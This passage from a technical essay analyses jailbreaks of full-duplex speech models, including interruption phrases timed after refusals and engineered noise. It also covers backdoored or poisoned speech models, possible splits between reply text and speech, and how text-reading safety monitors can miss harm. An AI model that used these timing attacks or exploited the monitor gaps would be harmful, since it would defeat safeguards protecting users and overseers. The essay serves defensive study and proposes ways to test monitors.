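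However, Roh and colleagues didn't count how often a refusal turned into a harmful answer, or compare the reply text with the audio. The claim that the text and speech changed together is an inference from how these models work. The attacker also doesn't need to interrupt the model. The same phrase was nearly as effective as an ordinary follow-up after the reply had ended, and on HarmBench it worked slightly better then than at one second. Timing the phrase well added about 10 points on AdvBench, but much of the danger seems to come from the phrase itself.

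The other two models reacted differently. FLM-Audio gave more harmful answers mainly when one of the other phrases came half a second after the request. Its rate of harmful answers then rose from 19.3 to 29.6 per cent on AdvBench and from 6.5 to 20.2 per cent on HarmBench. FLM-Audio had usually not begun to speak by then, so the phrase probably worked as an addition to the request. The same phrase had no such effect when it came one second after the request.

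When the phrase from the table interrupted BayLing-Duplex at one second, its rate of harmful answers fell from 41.2 to 15.3 per cent on AdvBench and from 31.3 to 8.8 per cent on HarmBench. The interruption may simply have cut its speech short rather than made the model safer. Consistent with this, when the phrase came after the reply had ended, the AdvBench rate was 40.3 per cent, almost the same as without an interruption.

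### Waiting for a written refusal

If attackers can read a model's reply text as it appears, they might use it to time their interruptions. Roh and colleagues tested this by watching the text stream for stock refusal phrases. When one appeared, they played the attack phrase in the next 80-millisecond frame, and otherwise they didn't interrupt.

On AdvBench, reading the text gave rates of 35.6 per cent for PersonaPlex and 48.6 per cent for PersonaPlex-RL, and waiting one second did as well or better. For PersonaPlex on HarmBench, the result of reading the text was between those for the two fixed delays.

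PersonaPlex-RL on HarmBench is the exception. Waiting for a refusal gave 30.2 per cent, compared with 27.0 per cent for the better fixed delay, and its results were also 5 and 6 points higher with the other two phrases. But playing the most effective phrase as soon as the request ended, which requires no access to the text, also gave 30.2 per cent. With three runs per condition, a difference of a few points is weak evidence that the text helped.

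Reading the text did let the attacker interrupt less often. On HarmBench, the PersonaPlex models wrote a stock refusal in only about 59 per cent of trials. The attacker stayed silent in the rest and still did about as well as when interrupting after a fixed delay. The benefit is modest, and hiding the text stream wouldn't remove much of it, because an attacker could wait to hear the refusal and interrupt a moment later.

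Roh and colleagues didn't test any defences beyond the system prompt. One possible defence is to force the rest of a refusal into the text stream once it starts, much as Moshi's developers forced a token into the stream to make the model speak on cue. This might stop the model from abandoning a refusal halfway through, but it wouldn't help against a phrase that arrives after the refusal ends. It would also make the assistant talk over users who interrupt to explain that it has misunderstood a harmless request.

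## Whether the speech can say something the text does not

Premise 3 is that the speech has the same meaning as the reply text. If this is false, a model could write a refusal and still speak the harmful instructions. Defenders have to consider that possibility, even though an attacker who gets the model to write a harmful reply doesn't need the speech to differ from the text.

### What counts as a split

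There is a text-speech split if a person reading the reply text and a person reading a perfect transcript of the audio would disagree about what the assistant agreed to do or what it told the user. Small differences in wording don't count.

*Interactive ASR* (2026), a paper on speech recognition, has a formula that makes splits countable. Let a_i be the text of reply i and v_i the words that a listener can hear in it. Over N replies,

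split rate = (1/N) · Σ [1 − J(a_i, v_i)], summed over i = 1 to N

J is 1 if the two have the same meaning and 0 if they don't. In the paper, a language model judges this and is told to focus on the main intent and key names and to ignore fillers and punctuation. The paper compares a recogniser's output with a correct transcript, but the formula works just as well for comparing reply text with speech.

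The table sorts some examples.

| Example | Split? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The voice mispronounces "password" | No | A listener still recognises the word |
| The text reads "Do not share the code" and the voice drops "not" | Yes | The advice is reversed |
| The text stream holds padding while the voice finishes a word | No | The word is already in the text |
| The text stream holds padding while the voice speaks new words | Yes | The speech has content that the text lacks |
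| The text refuses and the voice explains how to get into the neighbour's email | Yes | The text hides a harmful answer |
| The voice speaks harmless words in a threatening tone | No | The words match, and the harm is in the tone |
| The voice reads a harmless message in a copy of the neighbour's voice | No | The words match, and the harm is in the voice |
| The reasoning text works through the request and the voice refuses | No | Reasoning text is not a draft of the speech |

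Tone and copied voices are harms that no reply text could show, however faithfully the speech followed it.

A mismatch between the text and the speech is more dangerous when the text is acceptable and the speech is harmful, because a monitor that reads the text would miss the harm. If the text contains harmful instructions and the voice refuses, the monitor raises a false alarm.

### Why the voice could depart from the text

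Moshi's audio tokens depend on both the text token and the context vector, so a context vector that strongly favours a compliant answer could in principle outweigh a text token from a refusal.

Défossez and colleagues also trained Moshi partly without its text, hiding the text tokens 30 per cent of the time in the first stage of audio training. That stage lasted a million steps, compared with 140,000 for all the later audio stages together. They describe no such masking in the later stages, so Moshi's ability to speak without the text may have faded, but nobody seems to have checked.

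Nothing in the training objective directly requires the two to agree, either. For one frame, Moshi's loss is

loss = CE(text token) + Σ α_k · CE(audio token k) / Σ α_k

Cross-entropy (CE) is a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct token a lower probability. The weight α_k is 100 for semantic tokens and 1 for acoustic tokens. One term trains the model to predict the text in the training data, and the other trains it to predict the audio. No term compares the text and speech that the model generates in use, so any agreement between them has to come from the data.

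Models that pass hidden states to a separate speech generator have a different weak point. *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (Gong, 2026) describes an open model of this type with only about 0.1 billion parameters. Like Qwen3-Omni, it has a Thinker that generates text and a Talker that generates speech. The four-layer Talker takes as input its own earlier audio and hidden states from about halfway through the Thinker's eight layers.

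Gong uses a state from the middle of the network because it includes the surrounding context, which can determine pronunciation. For example, one common Chinese character is pronounced *de* or *di* depending on the sentence. States from later layers made the speech match the text less well, which Gong attributes to those layers being specialised for choosing the next written token. But, as in other models of this type, the states that help with pronunciation can also carry traces of the user's audio.

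Small departures from the text can also grow. *Experience-Calibrated Contrastive Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based Text-to-Speech* (2026) examines synthesisers that generate audio tokens from a fixed text. It distinguishes the text's influence on the speech from the influence of earlier audio and learned speech patterns. Once the speech has gone wrong, the model processes the text in the context of the wrong audio, so the error can persist even when the text's influence increases. The speech often stays fluent, so a listener may not notice the error.

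For example, a model refusing with "I can't help with that" might pronounce "can't" as "can". The audio so far would then be "I can", and the most natural continuation is an offer of help.

### What holds them together

Training strongly discourages such contradictions, however, because the text in the training data is either a transcript of the speech or the script for it. The data therefore contains many refusals in which text and voice agree, and almost none in which the text refuses and the voice complies. On ordinary inputs, the model should be very unlikely to say something that contradicts the text, but training gives less assurance on the unusual inputs that attackers look for.

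Moshi's design adds some feedback. The text token in each frame depends on the audio of earlier frames, so if the voice began a compliant answer, the text would tend to move toward compliance too, or the voice would move back toward the text. A split would have to survive this pull frame after frame, and a 20-second answer lasts 250 frames. In MiniMind-O, the Thinker reads the text stream and the Talker reads the audio, so the spoken reply doesn't feed back into the writing. If its voice went astray, the rest of the reply text would give no sign of it. (This comparison is an inference from the two designs, and no experiment has tested it.)

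Speech that did not follow the model's internal text would also lose much of its coherence. Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026), in *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models*, trained small models with and without an internal text stream on the same recordings. They gave each model about three seconds of speech to continue, transcribed the continuations and measured their perplexity, which is higher when a separate text model assigns the words lower probability. Lower perplexity suggests more coherent language.

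On one collection of varied English recordings, the text stream reduced perplexity from 182.1 to 52.7 but did not change how closely short sequences of sounds matched those of real speech. The speech-only model had evidently learned what English sounds like without learning to form good sentences. During training, the text became coherent before the speech did, as one would expect if the speech learns to follow the text.

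Moshi without its inner monologue was similarly poor at factual questions. The speech is therefore much less likely to give long, accurate harmful instructions by accident while the text contains a refusal than it is to accidentally leave out a "not".

However, this protection may weaken as models grow. Chou and colleagues also tested Llama-Mimi, a speech-only model with 7.5 billion parameters, trained on 240,000 hours of speech. Its perplexity was 52.6, almost the same as that of their own model with text, which had 0.46 billion parameters and 10,000 hours of training speech. A large enough speech-only model, it seems, can produce speech about as coherent as that of a small model with text.

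In their models with text, the speech stream also sometimes continued after the text stream had ended, so the researchers adjusted the sampling to make the two stop together. The extra sound may have been silence or noise rather than words.

### Mismatch in ordinary use

Researchers usually measure agreement by transcribing the speech with a separate recogniser and comparing the transcript with the reply text. *TELEVAL* (2025), a benchmark for Chinese voice assistants, does this because a reply's text and speech can differ in content, so scoring only the text is insufficient.

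Gong asked three models the same 20 English questions and told them to answer in one short sentence. The table gives the average difference between text and transcript, as a percentage. Character error rate is like word error rate but counts characters.

| Model | Parameters | Character error rate | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Omni | 0.5 billion | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Mini-Omni2 | 0.5 billion | 3.7 | 4.3 |
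| MiniMind-O | 0.1 billion | 9.6 | 9.7 |

The speech evidently follows the text closely most of the time. On 14 of the 20 questions, all three models had a character error rate of zero.

MiniMind-O's result is also much better than it looks. Its answer about the speed of light had a character error rate of 141 per cent, which accounts for nearly three quarters of its average. The average over the other 19 questions is 2.7 per cent. Gong attributes the high rate to the text giving the speed in digits while the recogniser wrote it out in words. The words have far more characters than the digits, so the number of errors can exceed the number of characters in the original text.

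Gong's conclusion that MiniMind-O struggles with answers of 16 to 30 words has little support in the results. The character error rate for that group was 13.3 per cent, but the group includes the answer about the speed of light, and the other ten answers averaged only about 0.5 per cent. *TELEVAL* reduces such problems by normalising the text and the transcript in the same way before comparing them.

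In a separate test, Gong varied the Talker's width (the length of the lists of numbers it works with) while keeping the Thinker the same size. The table gives character error rates for the standard model and for a mixture-of-experts version, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

| Talker width | Standard | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 8.97 | 9.00 |
| 512 | 17.45 | 12.65 |
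| 384 | 27.67 | 32.80 |

Halving the width of the speech generator roughly tripled the mismatch between text and speech. Premise 3 therefore depends heavily on the generator's capacity, and a developer who shrinks the generator to save computation could make the speech match the text less closely without changing how the model writes.

Models may speak longer replies less faithfully. *VocalBench-zh* (2025), which tests speech models in Mandarin, found that many models kept text and speech well aligned in concise answers, but several did notably worse in longer ones. The worst cases involved repeated phrases, missing fragments and speech that stopped too early. An early stop can change the meaning if the text ends with a warning. MiniMind-O showed no such trend in the test of Talker width. The standard model at full width had its highest error rate on short answers.

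Other studies compare the quality of the text and the speech instead of their wording. *Chain-of-Thought Training for Open E2E Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2025) reports that transcripts of its model's speech were about as good as the text replies behind them. In one test by Chou and colleagues, the internal text had a perplexity of 45.1 and the transcribed speech 53.0. These results are encouraging evidence that the speech is coherent, but they can't rule out splits between text and speech, because a fluent compliant answer would score as well as a fluent refusal.

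### How one word can matter more than the average

Suppose a model gives 1,000 spoken refusals of 20 words each, and in ten of them the voice says "can" instead of "can't". One refusal in a hundred now has the opposite meaning, but ten errors in 20,000 words add only 0.05 percentage points to the word error rate. Mini-Omni's rate of 1.9 per cent is nearly 40 times as high. Conversely, the number in the speed-of-light answer produced a huge error rate with no apparent change in meaning.

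Even so, a slip like this usually produces only a false offer of help. To explain how to get into the neighbour's account, the voice would have to say dozens of words that aren't in the text. If the text were a short refusal, those extra words would give the reply a very high error rate. Checking each reply would easily catch this, but an average over thousands of replies could hide it.

*SALMONN-duo* (2026) shows that word error rate is only loosely related to meaning, although it measured the user's speech rather than the model's. It compared how accurately a voice system answered the user's questions when given the correct text and when given a recogniser's transcript. On one set of questions, the transcripts had a word error rate of 4.47 per cent, and accuracy fell from 46.0 per cent with the correct text to 40.3 per cent with the transcripts. On another set, the word error rate was 10.59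 per cent, but accuracy rose from 43.9 to 47.7 per cent.

The recogniser adds errors of its own. Let a be the reply text, v the words actually spoken and r the recogniser's transcript, and let d be the number of word changes that separate two of them. Then

|d(a, r) − d(v, r)| ≤ d(a, v) ≤ d(a, r) + d(v, r)

If the text and the transcript differ by five words and the recogniser made four mistakes, the speech differs from the text by one to nine words. The recogniser's mistakes can exaggerate the mismatch or hide it, for instance if the text has "can't" and the recogniser writes "can't" where the voice clearly said "can".

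Speech recognisers sometimes invent whole phrases. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites earlier findings that about 1 per cent of Whisper's transcripts contain material with no basis in the audio, and that about 38 per cent of those, or roughly four transcripts in a thousand, are potentially harmful or misleading. If a model's speech really differed from its text in one reply in a thousand, transcripts with invented text could easily outnumber those replies.

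The problem is worst when a recording contains no speech. The same paper cites a test in which Whisper produced text for 40.3 per cent of such recordings. Anyone looking for hidden speech during Moshi's padding would mostly be transcribing near-silence, so many of the apparent discoveries would be false, and a person has to listen to the recordings to check them. *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025) used human listeners for this reason, who confirmed wrong words, repetitions, deletions and speech that became incoherent partway through.

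The small sample also limits the evidence. A model that split on 14 per cent of its answers would still show no splits on Gong's 20 questions one time in twenty. None of the questions called for a refusal, so the answers provide little evidence about how a model speaks refusals.

### Deliberate splits

Nobody seems to have published an example of a speech model whose text refuses a request while its speech complies, though unpublished examples may exist, such as in a company's internal testing. This is only weak evidence that such a split is impossible, because few people have looked for one. Most safety tests of speech models score either the written reply or a transcript of the speech, and detecting a split requires comparing the two.

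An attacker could try to cause a split through the user's audio, the speech generator or the training data.

Known attacks that use engineered noise and interruptions in the user's audio make a harmful written reply more likely, and the speech then presumably follows the text. To make the speech contradict the text, the audio would have to leave a written refusal likely while also making the model comply aloud. This should be harder than an ordinary jailbreak, because training has pushed the probability of such speech close to zero. An attacker would also gain little from the extra work unless a monitor was reading the text.

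Someone who tampers with the speech generator doesn't need to influence the text. This applies to cascades too, since a cascade satisfies premise 3 only if its synthesiser is trustworthy. In *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models*, Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) built several kinds of poisoned models, including a text-to-speech model that changes its tone of voice when a trigger appears but leaves the words the same. This is the closest deliberate case, but it counts as a harm in the voice rather than a split between speech and text.

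Suri and colleagues are mainly concerned with how poisoned models spread. An attacker can modify a popular model, keep its benchmark scores high and publish it as an improved version. In the month of 2025 that they examined, modified versions accounted for about 350,000 of the 6.1 million downloads of text-to-speech models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Nothing suggests that those versions were malicious, but many people install speech generators that someone other than the original developer has altered.

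A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave only when a trigger appears. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) implanted backdoors in speech language models through corrupted training examples. The aim was to corrupt one task, such as identifying the speaker's emotion, while the model still transcribed the recording and judged the speaker's age and gender correctly. Transcription was harder to corrupt than the other tasks, and a single trigger that worked on the other tasks had no effect on it.

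In *You Are the Trigger*, a particular person's ordinary voice triggers the backdoor. When that person speaks, the backdoor changes the transcript in a cascaded system, or the model's output in an end-to-end system. The system works normally for everyone else.

Both studies show that tampering with training can corrupt a speech model selectively, which would be necessary to deliberately make its speech differ from its text. But neither study tested whether generated speech could contradict the text. In principle, the usual training method could teach a model to do this, because the model learns to reproduce whatever pairs of text and audio are in its training data.

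### Text that steers the voice without being spoken

A related experiment confirms that text can control a model's speech even when the model doesn't read the text aloud. In *SteerablePlex*, Zheng, Züfle and colleagues (2026) wanted a full-duplex speech model to play a user in tests of other assistants and stick to a script. They started from PersonaPlex and added a separate text model to direct it. The text model follows the conversation and, when needed, inserts a short written instruction such as "Ask for a latte" into the speech model's text stream.

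Special markers enclose the instruction. While the model processes it, both audio streams receive silence tokens and conversation time does not advance, so the steering works through text, not audio. Zheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the model to follow instructions reliably without making it worse at timing its speech, but they noticed that the original PersonaPlex could already follow short commands inserted this way.

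The inserted text was never a draft of the reply, so its absence from the audio is not a split. A program that compared the whole text stream with the audio would still report the inserted words as missing unless it recognised the markers and skipped the text between them.

The experiment gives mixed support for premise 3. It adds to the evidence that text in Moshi-style models strongly influences the speech that follows, but it also shows that a model can speak some of the words in its text stream and act on others without saying them. Models learn to read their text aloud, and further training can add exceptions. SteerablePlex's exceptions are useful and clearly marked, but a tampered model's might not be.

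### Harms in the sound of the voice

Even if the speech matched the text perfectly, it could still be harmful because of how the voice sounds. Arora and colleagues point out that generated speech raises every concern that generated text does, plus others that come from the information in the voice beyond the words. *Recent Advances in Speech Language Models* (2024), another survey, gives erotic speech as an example of content that can be inappropriate because of its sound.

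*Synthetic Voices, Real Threats* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how people use speech models to produce hateful recordings. Two conventional synthesisers read out every hateful sentence they were given. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-audio refused 87.0 per cent of attempts on a collection of 413 English sentences, but a combination of attacks reduced its refusals to 13.6 per cent. In many of these cases, the text accompanying the audio also contained the harmful words, so the recordings are not examples of harmful speech that is missing from the text.

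Chen and colleagues cite research finding that tone, pitch and volume can make abuse seem worse or make its intent clearer. They didn't measure this effect in their own experiments. They scored the harmfulness of each recording from a transcript, so a sentence would get the same score whether it was spoken in a flat or a venomous tone.

The choice of voice made a small difference even to those transcripts. With two male voices, GPT-4o-mini-audio refused somewhat less often than with two female ones, and its words scored as somewhat more toxic. The comparison covered only four voices, so the difference may have little to do with gender. But it suggests that a developer who tests refusals in one voice may get different results in another.

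Copied voices are a clearer case of harm that can't be detected from the reply text. MiniMind-O can imitate a voice from a short sample and a numerical description of the speaker. The Talker receives both, while the Thinker's prompt stays the same. On a scale where 1 means an identical voice, Gong measured an average similarity of 0.65 for the standard model with five built-in voices and 0.57 with seven new ones. The text "Please call me back about the account" would be the same whether the model spoke it in a stock voice or a copy of a neighbour's.

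Software that examines the audio itself may not catch this either. Chen and colleagues ran a leading detector of synthetic speech on GPT-4o-mini-audio's recordings, and it identified no more than 25 per cent of them as synthetic. Those recordings used the model's stock voices, so the test doesn't show how well the detector would identify a copy of a real person's voice.

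## Using internal text as a monitor, and testing whether it can be trusted

A monitor that reads text can't help with harm that comes from how a voice sounds, but most dangerous answers are dangerous because of their words. A monitor can help with those if it gets the words soon enough to act (premise 4).

A monitor can read the model's own request text, its reply text, or a separate recogniser's transcript of the user's audio or the model's speech.

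| What the monitor reads | What it catches | What it misses | Does it fail together with the speaking model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's request text | Harmful words in the request | Words the model mishears, and requests hidden in noise or music | Often, because one mishearing can spoil both the transcript and the answer |
| The model's reply text | Harmful answers, whatever attack led to them | Text-speech splits, and answers that are harmful only in light of the request | Yes, if the harm never appears in the text |
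| A separate transcript of the user's audio | Harmful words, including some that the model misheard | Words the recogniser mishears, and hidden requests | Less often, though some noise misleads both |
| A separate transcript of the model's speech | Harmful speech, including splits | Harm in the tone or voice, and words the recogniser mishears | Seldom, but this text arrives last |

If the speaking model misses the word "neighbour's" in the email request, its request text and reply text both look harmless. A separate recogniser may well catch the word. The monitor could then use that transcript and the reply text to recognise that the advice is for getting into someone else's account.

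Engineered noise can garble the transcript of a spoken request, as in *SPIRIT*, where "bomb" was transcribed as "van". Such a transcript would mislead a monitor, but a harmful answer would still appear in the reply text. It therefore makes sense to check the reply text together with a separate transcript of the request.

Monitoring a live system is harder than judging responses in most experiments. Roh and colleagues gave their harm classifier the original written request alongside each transcribed answer, but a live monitor has to rely on a transcript of the request, which may contain errors.

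The chance that a harmful answer gets through is

P(model complies) × P(monitor misses it | model complies)

Suppose, for illustration, that the model complies with 10 per cent of attacked requests and the monitor misses 10 per cent of harmful requests overall. If the two fail independently, 1 per cent of attacks get through. But if the noise that makes the model comply also garbles the monitor's transcript, the monitor might miss 60 per cent of the requests the model complies with, and 6 per cent of attacks would get through. Defenders should therefore test a monitor on requests where the model has failed.

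Reply text does well by this standard because an attack that works by making the model write a harmful reply also exposes that reply to the monitor. An attacker who knew about the monitor would need a reply that is harmful to the user but looks harmless to the classifier, which is harder than getting the model to comply.

### How much the user hears before the sound stops

Suppose a monitor needs 300 milliseconds to check a piece of text. If the text appears at the same time as its sound, the user would hear about four 80-millisecond frames before the monitor could stop the speech. Moshi's text appears about one frame before its sound, so the user would hear about three.

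That is roughly one word, which would be a small leak if one word were enough to judge. But a single word seldom settles whether a reply is harmful. "Sure" can introduce a recipe or a plan for a burglary. The monitor needs a span of text, and the model takes time to write it. Let S be the time it takes to write the span, C the time for the check and L the lookahead. The amount of the span's speech that the user hears is then

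speech heard = max(0, S + C − L)

The table applies this to a span of 14 tokens, or about ten words, and a check that takes 0.3 seconds. The assumed rate is 3.5 text tokens per second of speech. For SpeechGPT, the assumed reply is 35 words long and written at 100 tokens per second. All times are approximate and in seconds.

| Arrangement | Time to write the span | Lookahead | Speech heard |
|---|---|---|---|
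| Text written at speaking pace, no lookahead | 4.0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Text written at speaking pace, 2-second lookahead | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| FLM-Audio, which writes a sentence without gaps | 1.1 | 0.16 | 1.3 |
| SpeechGPT, which writes the whole reply first | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0 |

A 2-second lookahead lets the monitor finish checking a single word with 1.7 seconds to spare, but it isn't enough for a ten-word span written at speaking pace. It also delays the start of the reply by 2 seconds, which users would notice, since Défossez and colleagues cite an average gap of 230 milliseconds between speakers in natural conversation, measured over ten languages.

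Moshi can't avoid this delay by generating text faster, because it needs the user's audio for each frame before it can generate the next. A longer lookahead would also commit it to words before it received what the user said in the meantime. A system that waits for the user to finish can generate text at full speed, so premise 4 is much easier to satisfy in a turn-based assistant than in a full-duplex one.

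Some simple checks don't need a long span. The attacker in Roh and colleagues' tests detected a stock refusal phrase and acted in the next frame, and a defender could do the same. But the phrase shows only that the model has started to refuse, and an interruption may still change the rest of the reply. Roh and colleagues couldn't run this test on BayLing-Duplex because they had no access to the text as the model generated it. A monitor would face the same obstacle, however far ahead the text ran.

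### Transcripts from OpenAI and Google

Developers who build on commercial speech models can monitor only the text that the company gives them, and some of it isn't internal text.

OpenAI's transcript of the user is one example. According to *server events*, a reference for OpenAI's realtime speech service, the speaking model takes in audio directly, and a separate recognition model transcribes it if developers switch transcription on. OpenAI describes the transcript as "a rough guide" because it may differ from the speaking model's interpretation. Transcription begins when the service or the developer's software marks the user's audio as complete. It runs alongside the reply, so the transcript can arrive before or after the reply.

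OpenAI sends a transcript of the reply with the audio by default. The documentation for its Java library, *Class ResponseAudioTranscriptDeltaEvent*, calls this a "model-generated transcription of audio output". This suggests the transcript is made from the speech, but it doesn't make clear whether the speaking model writes the text or whether the text exists before the audio.

Text that comes first and guides the speech is reply text, and it lets a monitor check some of the reply before it is spoken. Text that another model transcribes from the finished audio is probably closer to what the user hears, but it doesn't allow this early check, and its agreement with the audio is not evidence that text controls the speech.

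OpenAI's *Realtime conversations*, a guide for developers, also warns that the model can't align transcript and audio precisely. When a user interrupts, the log may not show exactly which words the user heard. The gpt-realtime-2 model can reason before it answers, but the guide's list of messages for a spoken reply doesn't include one for reasoning text, so a developer's monitor apparently can't read it.

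Developers can also get a transcript of the user's speech from the speaking model. OpenAI's *realtime out of band transcription* shows how to request one after each turn, as a separate text response that is never added to the conversation. The model can use the whole conversation to work out unclear words. However, it doesn't use this transcript to produce its spoken reply, and noise that misleads the model when it answers may also mislead it when it transcribes.

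Transcripts can affect later replies, though. According to OpenAI's *Developer notes on the Realtime API*, the service saves tokens by dropping some of the audio when a transcript is available. For those parts of the conversation, the model presumably has to rely on the text, including any errors in it.

Google's equivalent service makes both transcripts optional, according to its *Live API* reference. Google sends the user's transcript independently of its other messages, with no guaranteed order. It treats the reply's transcript as part of the generated output and tries to send it close to the matching audio, but doesn't guarantee which arrives first. Developers therefore can't count on the transcript alone for any lookahead.

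It is less clear which model writes Google's transcripts. The settings let developers bias a "speech recognition model" toward particular terms, which suggests that a separate recogniser writes them. But Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* describes a feature in which "the model generates text transcripts and audio responses", which suggests that the speaking model does.

Google's "smart" transcription mode would be a poor choice for a monitor because it removes false starts and applies the speaker's corrections. If a user said "my neighbour's, I mean my, email", the transcript might leave out the neighbour. The default mode keeps the words as spoken.

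Google's service makes buffering easier because it generates content as fast as it can, rather than at speaking pace, and leaves the developer's software to play it in real time. A developer could check the transcript of the start of a reply before playing it, then check the rest while the user listens. This would cause a pause at the beginning instead of a delay throughout.

Developers have reported cases where Google's transcripts differed from the audio, though nobody seems to have verified these reports:

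- In a forum post titled *Gemini Live API*, a developer said "My wifi doesn't work" and got the transcript "My wife isn't well". The model answered the question about the wifi.
- Another post, *Live API Input Transcription Stops After ~100 Chunks Despite Audio Processing Continuing*, describes a transcript that stopped after about ten seconds of speech. The model could still answer questions about what the user said afterwards.
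- In *Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio skipping letters during "Spelling Out" tasks*, the transcript of the reply spelled names correctly while the audio skipped letters. A listener could write down the wrong name, so this may be a split, but a playback fault could have the same effect.

The second report is the most worrying for monitoring, because a user could put the harmful part of a request after the point where the transcript stops.

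### Moderation of commercial speech

There seems to be no full public account of what moderation either company runs on these transcripts. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes checks, introduced with GPT-5, that detect and halt hazardous information. It also shows how to attach a user identifier to a realtime session. Neither establishes that a classifier checks a spoken reply before the user hears it.

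Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* lists built-in filters that developers can't configure and Model Armor, a tool that screens for jailbreaks and harmful content. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* covers models that generate text, so it is weak evidence about speech from the Live API.

Developers can add their own checks. OpenAI's guide explains how to turn off automatic replies so that software can moderate the user's input first, though this slows the reply. The built-in transcript starts late for this purpose, but OpenAI and Google also sell recognisers that return text while the user is still talking. OpenAI's *Realtime transcription* recommends gpt-live-transcribe, and Google's *Live transcription with Gemini Live API* describes gemini-3.5-transcribe-live. A recogniser from a different company than the speaking model may be safer, since two models from one company could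 share training data and mistakes.

The assistant needs something to say when the monitor blocks a reply. OpenAI's guide gives an example where the model receives an instruction to speak fixed words, without any of the earlier conversation. A developer could use this to deliver a refusal without the attacker's audio in the input. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the model will follow such instructions, so a recorded refusal would be more reliable.

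### Scoring the text and the speech separately

A developer who wants to rely on reply text needs to know how often it misrepresents the speech. Existing safety scores don't measure this because each covers only the text, like Moshi's score, or only the speech, like Roh and colleagues' scores for transcribed audio.

A suitable test would put harmful spoken requests to a model and save the text and audio of each reply. One judge would decide from the text alone whether the model refused or complied, and another would decide from the audio alone. Here are invented results for 1,000 requests.

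| | Speech refuses | Speech complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text refuses | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| Text complies | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

Scoring only the text gives an attack success rate of 5 per cent, but users heard a harmful answer 7.5 per cent of the time, so the text-only score understates the rate by a third. Even a monitor that judged every text perfectly would miss a larger share, 30 of the 75 harmful answers (40 per cent), and would raise five false alarms.

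The test has to compare the text and speech of each reply, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. If the model had written a harmful reply but refused aloud 30 times instead of five, both scores would be 7.5 per cent, even though text and speech disagreed on 60 requests.

The test must use the text that the model wrote while generating the speech. If a tester uses a commercial transcript that another model made from the audio, the test compares the audio with itself. Confused replies need their own category, and a reply that refuses but then gives the instructions counts as compliance.

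A speech recogniser can transcribe the audio, but its mistakes can create false mismatches between the internal text and the speech, or hide real ones. People should therefore listen to every apparent mismatch and to a random sample of the replies where the text and transcript agree.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the test finds no splits. If the true split rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence, set this probability to 5 per cent:

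(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If there are no splits in 300 trials, the true rate is probably below 1 per cent. If there are none in 720, the number of requests in Roh and colleagues' set, the rate is probably below about 0.4 per cent, which could still mean about 4,000 splits in every million harmful requests.

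Repeating a request adds less evidence than it seems to, because a request that causes a split once may do so again. Roh and colleagues ran each condition three times, so their 2,160 replies to 720 requests aren't 2,160 independent trials. Close variants of one request cause the same problem.

The number of trials also has to match the claim. The worst case for a monitor is harmful speech alongside a written refusal, so only trials with a written refusal count towards an estimate of how often it happens. In Roh and colleagues' tests, PersonaPlex wrote a stock refusal for roughly 555 of the 720 requests. If none of those had led to harmful speech, the upper bound on the rate of this failure among written refusals would be about 0.5 per cent.

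None of this limits an attacker who searches for splits, because the bound applies to requests like those in the test and the attacker can choose very different ones. Even an attacker who tries requests at random can cause a split by trying many times. If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a split, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one.

An attacker who optimises the audio can succeed far more often than that. In *SPIRIT*'s tests of ordinary jailbreaks, random noise got no compliant answers to 246 requests, which by the same rule suggests a success rate below about 1.2 per cent, but engineered noise succeeded on most of the same requests. Testers therefore have to search for splits themselves, with access to the model's weights if possible, and report how hard they searched. A failed search is some evidence of safety, but no simple formula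 shows how much.

### Replacing the reply text

The two-by-two test measures whether text and speech agree, but not why. They might agree because the text controls the speech, or because both follow from the same internal state. In the second case, an attack that makes them disagree might be easier to find.

To tell these apart, a tester can change the text and see whether the speech follows. In a model like Moshi, the procedure would be:

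1. Play a request that the model normally answers, and save its reply text.
2. Play the same recording again, but force a refusal into the text stream.
3. Let the model generate the audio freely, and judge what it says.

The tester could keep the timing natural by letting the model choose the padding between words, as Moshi's developers did when they used a variant of Moshi as a speech synthesiser.

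Forcing text may disturb the speech whatever the words are, so the tester also needs a control run that forces the model's own original reply. With "do" meaning that the tester sets the text, the effect of the text is

P(speech complies | do(text = original reply)) − P(speech complies | do(text = refusal))

In an invented example, the speech complies with 95 per cent of requests when the original text is kept and 5 per cent when a refusal replaces it. The 90-point difference is strong evidence that the text controls the speech on these requests. The 5 per cent that comply despite the refusal are splits, and a tester should examine them closely. Garbled speech or silence would be inconclusive. To avoid producing dangerous recordings, the tester could begin with harmless questions and swap one answer in the text for another, such as "Madrid" for "Paris".

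Models that pass hidden states to a separate speech generator, such as Qwen3-Omni, need two versions of the check. In the first, the tester replaces the text but keeps the hidden states from the original answer, to see whether the speech follows the text or the hidden states when they conflict. In the second, the language model processes the forced refusal and computes new hidden states. The second version is closer to normal use, but the new states can still contain information from the user's audio.

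This check is most useful with recordings that have already jailbroken the model. If the speech follows a forced refusal even then, a monitor that detects harm in the reply text could replace the rest with a refusal instead of just cutting the sound. The model would speak the refusal in its normal voice. The tester would have to keep recording after the refusal ends, because the model might return to the harmful answer once its text is no longer forced.
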